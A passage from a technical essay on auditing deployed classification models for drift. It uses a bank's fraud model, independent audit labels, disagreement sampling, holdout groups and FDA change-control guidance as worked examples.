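*Who Drifted* (2026) offers a way to check whether a reference has itself changed. It deals with systems in which one language model judges another's output. At regular intervals, the judge scores an item from a fixed set with human labels. Changes in the judged system don't affect these items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The bank can use a simpler check because it only needs to know whether its copy still gives the same answers. It stores a few hundred payments with the copy's original decisions and occasionally runs them through the copy again. A decision tree should reproduce every decision, so a single difference shows that something in the copy or its inputs has changed.

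The bank had better grounds for updating the copy its main alarm uses once the head of the fraud department has reviewed the differences and approved the current rule. A copy of that rule then becomes the alarm's new standard, with a fresh baseline. Updating on a fixed schedule would be simpler, but the bank would be adopting whatever rule the live model had at the time. The earlier copies stay in the series, because several changes that each looked harmless may add up to a rule that nobody would have approved in one step.

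## Checking against labels the model never learns from

Once the bank finds payments on which the live model and March's copy disagree, it has to find out which is right. The training labels cannot settle this, because the live model has learned from them and will usually match them, whatever caused the labels to change. The bank needs *audit labels*, which come from a source independent of the model and are never used to train it.

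### What makes a label independent

The labeller must not see the model's output or be able to infer it. If the bank sends only blocked payments to its audit team, the team knows what the model decided. The bank should mix blocked and passed payments and remove anything that reveals the decision. An investigator who has spent a year reading the model's suggestions may also have started to apply its criteria, so the audit team should ideally consist of people who don't work with the model.

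In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration asks medical device manufacturers whether mistakes in the test labels are independent of the device's mistakes or tend to coincide with them. This can make a large difference to the measured error. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of cases and the labeller on 5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of cases, and the audit records an error of 10 + 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 14 percent. If the labeller is wrong only where the model is wrong, the audit records 5 percent.

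Audit labels must also stay out of training, including indirect uses such as choosing the model's settings or deciding which of two versions to release. The FDA calls this sequestration and defines it to mean that developers cannot access the test data for development. The bank can test for leaks by replacing all the audit labels with random ones and retraining. If the resulting model differs at all, the labels have leaked. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), a paper on choosing between versions of a deployed model, reports a similar check. Replacing the labels withheld for evaluation did not change which cases the method selected for labelling.

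Finally, the labellers need a dated, written standard, because even people who never see the model can pick up new labelling habits from their colleagues. The bank's standard might state that a payment is fraud if the cardholder did not authorise it, and that a subscription the customer forgot to cancel is not fraud. The audit team applies the 1 March version until someone with the authority to change it issues a new one.

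### A fixed set or fresh samples

The bank can either label one set of stored payments and run every later version of the model on it, or label a new random sample of current payments each month.

A fixed set costs money only once, and its results are repeatable. If the model made 50 mistakes on the set in March and makes 62 in June, the mix of payments cannot explain the difference. But after real drift, a model can score worse on the set because it has adapted correctly. In a set from February, small petrol-station purchases are labelled legitimate, so a live model that correctly learned to block them in April will make more mistakes on the set than it did before.

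A fixed test set can also influence development if engineers use it repeatedly. Suppose the bank's engineers try 20 versions of the model, all with a true error of 5 percent, on the same 1,000 payments. Each result has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 would show an error of about 3.7 percent on average, and the engineers would think they had improved the model. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the apparent improvement would be smaller in practice. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they prevent this.

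Fresh random samples stay current and are hard to leak because nobody has seen the payments before, but they need many labels. At an error rate near 5 percent, the bank would have to label about 4,000 payments in each of two months for a rise of 1 point to be twice its standard error. Gama and colleagues use the Hoeffding bound, which holds for any error rate, and calculate that a single estimate needs 18,444 cases to be within 1 point of the truth with 95 percent probability. At an error rate of 5 percent, the usual approximation gives about 1,800.

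Gama and colleagues also prove that the model's own error rate and its error on a large held-out set converge to the same value when the data are stable and the learner approaches the best possible rule. If the bank finds that the audit error rate is well above the model's own error rate, the audit labels and the training labels probably follow different standards, or the audit team is making more mistakes than the investigators.

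### Labelling only the disagreements

When the question is whether the live model or its frozen copy is better, the bank can manage with far fewer labels. As with February's and April's rules, only the disagreements can make the two error rates differ, and exactly one model is right on each of them. Let d be the disagreement rate and q the share of disagreements on which the live model is right. Then

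error_live − error_frozen = d(1 − q) − dq = d(1 − 2q)

Suppose the models disagree on 4 percent of payments. The bank draws 100 of these disagreements at random and labels them, and the live model is right on 35. The difference is 0.04 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.012, so the live model is 1.2 points worse than the copy. With n labelled disagreements, the standard error is

2d · √( q(1 − q) / n )

or about 0.4 points here. The bank can treat d as known, because it can count disagreements on every payment without any labels.

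The bank would need about 2,700 labels to get the same precision by scoring both models on a random sample of all payments. The models would disagree on only about 110 of those payments, and the labels for the other 2,600 cannot affect the difference.

McNemar's test, which Gama and colleagues use to compare two classifiers on a stream, relies on the same fact. Its basic form counts the cases that each model alone gets right, squares the difference between the two counts, and divides by their sum. Here that gives (65 − 35)² / 100 = 9, well above the 3.84 threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

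The same 100 payments may also have training labels, which the bank can compare with the audit labels. Suppose the live model matches the training labels on 80 payments but the audit labels on only 35. It is 2.4 points better than March's copy by the training labels, but 1.2 points worse by the written standard. The two sets of labels must differ on at least 45 payments, so the audit team can read those cases and see what the investigators are now doing differently.

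With more than two possible labels, both models can be wrong when they disagree. The difference is then d times the share of disagreements on which the copy is right minus the share on which the live model is right. One label can also score many models at once. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* uses this in a method called PORTAL, which compares candidate versions of a model under a shared budget of labels. The bank could score its whole series of monthly copies on every audited payment.

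### Mistakes that both models make

Labelled disagreements reveal nothing about payments on which the models agree. If thieves invent a method that both models miss, both error rates rise by the same amount, and d and q stay where they were. To find such mistakes, the bank has to label some agreements as well. If s is the share of agreements on which both models are wrong, the live model's error is

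error_live = d(1 − q) + (1 − d)s

Suppose the bank labels 300 random agreements and finds 12 shared mistakes, so s is 4 percent. The live model's error is then 2.6 + 3.8 = 6.4 percent, and the copy's is 5.2 percent. The standard error of each figure is about 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the difference between them. The 400 labels therefore give a good comparison of the two models but only a rough estimate of each one's error. If the bank had found no shared mistakes among the 300, it could have ruled out only values of s above about 1 percent.

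Stratified sampling means splitting payments into groups and fixing the number of labels for each. Importance sampling draws the informative cases more often and then gives them less weight. If the bank draws doubtful payments ten times as often as ordinary ones, each counts a tenth as much, and the estimate is still right on average. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines the two for models with very low error rates and small labelling budgets. Under mild conditions, the combination has a lower expected squared error than either technique alone, even if the bank can only roughly guess which cases are informative, though very bad guesses can limit the gain.

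If the bank used the live model's own confidence to choose the doubtful payments, it would rarely select those the model confidently misjudges because it has learned a wrong rule, and these are the most important to check. Giving every payment a minimum chance of selection reduces the risk of missing them.

### Reading four signals together

With audit labels, the bank has four figures to watch. The table shows how they should look after some common changes, once enough cases have accumulated.

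| What happened | Live model's own error rate | Frozen reference's error on training labels | Disagreement rate | Live model's error on audit labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant changed | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Fraud changed and the live model learned the new pattern | normal | high | high | normal |
| Investigators changed their standard without approval and the live model followed | normal | high | high | high |
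| Fraud changed and the live model has not learned it yet | high | high | normal | high |
| Fraud changed, both models miss it, and reviewers accept the live model's mistakes | near normal | near normal | normal | high |
| Training labels became noisier at random | high | high | near normal | near normal |

When the investigators alone change their standard, the live model's own error rate is the only measure that still looks normal. Suppose their new policy flips the labels on 4 percent of payments, all of which March's model had decided correctly. Once the live model has learned the policy, its own error rate returns to 5 percent, but its error on the audit labels is 9 percent. The frozen reference has an error of 9 percent on the training labels, and the two models disagree on 4 percent of payments.

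The first three signals look the same whether thieves have changed their method and the live model has learned it correctly, or the investigators have departed from the written standard. Only the audit labels separate the two cases, and the quickest way to get them is to label the disagreements between the live model and March's copy. The live model will be right on most of these if fraud has changed, and March's copy will be right on most if the investigators have departed from the standard.

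The hardest case is when reviewers accept the live model's mistakes, because the frozen reference does not help. Both models still apply March's rule, so they agree with each other and with the reviewers' labels. The bank would find the problem only by labelling a random sample of the cases where the models agree, which is a good reason to keep doing so even when the disagreement rate is low.

Real changes often overlap, and a small audit sample can easily miss a rise of a point or two, so the table is a guide to what the bank should investigate first.

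### When labels are scarce or late

The usual objection is that independent labels take too much work to produce. In an extreme example, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Weak Supervision on Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Suprem, 2020) describes a system that looks for reports of landslides and other disasters in a stream of more than 500 million posts a day. Suprem estimates that labelling even 0.01 percent of them by hand would take more than 20 people working eight hours a day. That is 50,000 posts, at about 12 seconds each.

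An audit's precision, however, depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on their share of the stream. At an error rate of 5 percent, 1,000 random labels give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points whether the stream has 100,000 cases or 500 million. At Suprem's pace, one person could produce 1,000 labels in half a day. Fraud cases take longer. If each takes ten minutes, the 400 labels in the earlier example would take one investigator 67 hours, less than half a month's work.

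Suprem also labelled about 5 percent of the stream by matching posts to news articles and government reports. The people who wrote those reports had never seen the classifier, but the system trained on the labels, so they were not audit labels. Matching could also only confirm that a post was about a real disaster. A post without a matching report might be about a landslide that no newspaper covered, so it could not safely be labelled irrelevant.

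Another way to reduce human labelling is to have a program produce provisional labels and use some human labels to correct their bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) bases an alarm on this idea. Suppose a second model labels 100,000 payments, and the live model's error rate against those labels is 3.0 percent. On 500 randomly chosen payments that people have also labelled, the live model's error rate is 3.2 percent against the second model's labels and 5.2 percent against the human ones. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5.0 percent. The bank needs fewer human labels when the provisional labels match them more closely.

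Estimating the live model's error from its own probabilities would be cheaper still, because it needs no human labels. According to the same paper, methods without labels can limit false alarms only by assuming that these probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. A model that has learned the investigators' new policy may give forgotten subscriptions a 95 percent chance of being fraud. Its estimated error on them would then be 5 percent, even though it is wrong on nearly all of them by the written standard.

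*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a label-free alarm meant to ignore harmless shifts in the data. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data change. Every label-free method needs such assumptions, because if the investigators change their standard while customers behave as before, the unlabelled payments look the same.

The better argument for D3M is that labels may not exist yet. Many models predict events far in the future. Card fraud has a milder form of this problem because a cardholder may take weeks to notice a theft, so an audit of April's decisions might not be complete until June. The bank may have to wait to learn whether the cardholder authorised a payment, which is a question of fact. But the audit team can decide the same day whether a forgotten subscription counts as fraud, because that is a question about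 the standard. An audit should therefore reveal a change in the investigators' standard quickly, even if it doesn't quickly reveal a new method of theft.

Late labels can also distort the estimate if the bank scores only the payments whose labels have arrived. Thefts tend to be confirmed first, while a payment can be confirmed as legitimate only after the dispute period ends, so a sample scored after ten days would contain too many thefts. The bank can avoid this by scoring every monthly sample at the same age, say 60 days, and using the disagreement rate as an early signal until then.

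### Holdout groups

Even an independent labeller who waits for the outcome sometimes cannot produce the right label, because somebody has already acted on the prediction. For example, a doctor may treat a high-risk patient, who then stays well. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to best practice without a score, and the hospital fits the next score to their outcomes.

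Their example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. A new score fitted to data from all women would underestimate the risk for those women, because they rarely fall ill when they take aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that women who received a score but no aspirin are not an adequate substitute for a random group.

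The size of the group involves a trade-off. If n of N patients go without a score, the expected total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n others. A larger group leaves more people without a score but improves the score for everyone else. If the avoidable part of k₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large.

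For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, the calculation gave a group of 10,271 out of about 400,000 women, or 2.6 percent. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. These figures are only illustrative because part of the calculation used synthetic data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend choosing a group slightly too large rather than too small, because costs can rise faster below the best size than above it.

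They admit that the proposal looks ethically doubtful. Women in the holdout group have a higher risk of pre-eclampsia, because doctors without the score are less accurate in choosing who should take aspirin. They argue that without such a group, the score eventually becomes inaccurate for everybody. They prove that, if risks drift gradually and a more accurate score does more good, the excess cost of never updating or of refitting to all patients grows at least in proportion to the population, whereas with a holdout group it can grow more slowly. They also accept that the method is unsuitable where it would be wrong to leave even one patient without a score.

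The group's labels are free of the score's influence only if the score doesn't affect how the doctors treat the group. A doctor who has learned which patients the score usually flags may treat similar patients in the group the same way. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning separate doctors to the group where that is acceptable. The group's outcomes still train the next score, so they can't serve as audit labels, but a hospital could keep some of them out of training and use those for the audit.

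A lender could do something similar by accepting a small random share of the applicants its model refuses. If the model refuses 30,000 people a year, and the lender accepts 300 of them at random and half repay, the lender takes on 150 defaults but can estimate the share of good payers among the people the model refuses, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

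A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer of a medical device make planned changes without a new application for each, once the FDA has authorised the plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends these three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers which changes still require a new submission.

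The 2024 version set out the testing in detail and covered much of what makes a label independent. It said manufacturers should keep test data away from developers and explain why their labels are the best available, how uncertain the labels are, and whether they differ from those used for the original authorisation. If clinicians provide the labels, the manufacturer should state how many took part, what qualifications they had and what information they saw.

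The FDA also recommended testing every modified device against both the last version and the original. The comparison with the original guards against small losses that add up over many updates, as a fixed reference does at the bank. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms, and the retrained alarm's sensitivity has to stay within a set margin of the original's.

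If a manufacturer cannot resolve a change's test failure, it should record this and not release the change. The 2024 version also included questions about plans for monitoring devices in use and for returning to an earlier version. A plan may include automatic updates, even for a device that adapts continuously, but the agency considers these more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go. A live model under such a plan would have to pass its tests before each change took effect, or stay within limits the manufacturer had tested in advance.

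The FDA asks manufacturers how they will choose the sample size and how often they will monitor performance, but its guidance sets no general sample size or schedule for fresh labels. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

### Whose standard the audit applies

One could object that audit labels only replace the investigators' opinions with the audit team's. The audit team also has its own criteria, makes mistakes and may become stricter over the years, as the people who rated language models apparently did.

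Random mistakes do limited damage. If the audit team mislabels a share m of the disagreements at random, the measured difference between the models becomes

d(1 − 2q)(1 − 2m)

With m at 10 percent, the 1.2-point difference in the earlier example shrinks to about 1.0 point. The audit becomes less sensitive, but the better model still scores higher on average as long as m is below one half. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the team consistently misreads the rule on subscriptions, the wrong model may score higher, and more labels will only make the bank more confident in that result.

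The bank can use the fixed set to check the team's labeling, even after the set has become too old to test the model. Each month, it can mix 50 payments from the set into the team's batch without telling the team which ones they are. These payments already have agreed labels under the written standard, so if the team starts to label them differently, its criteria have changed. Having two people label some payments separately would also show where the standard is unclear.

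None of this shows that the standard itself is right. Customers may think the bank should treat forgotten subscriptions as fraud, and the head of the fraud department may come to agree. The bank then issues a new, dated version of the standard, and the audit team labels one sample under both versions. Suppose the live model's error rate on this sample is 9 percent under the old version and 5 percent under the new one. The model and the payments are the same in both cases, so the 4-point difference comes entirely from the new definition.
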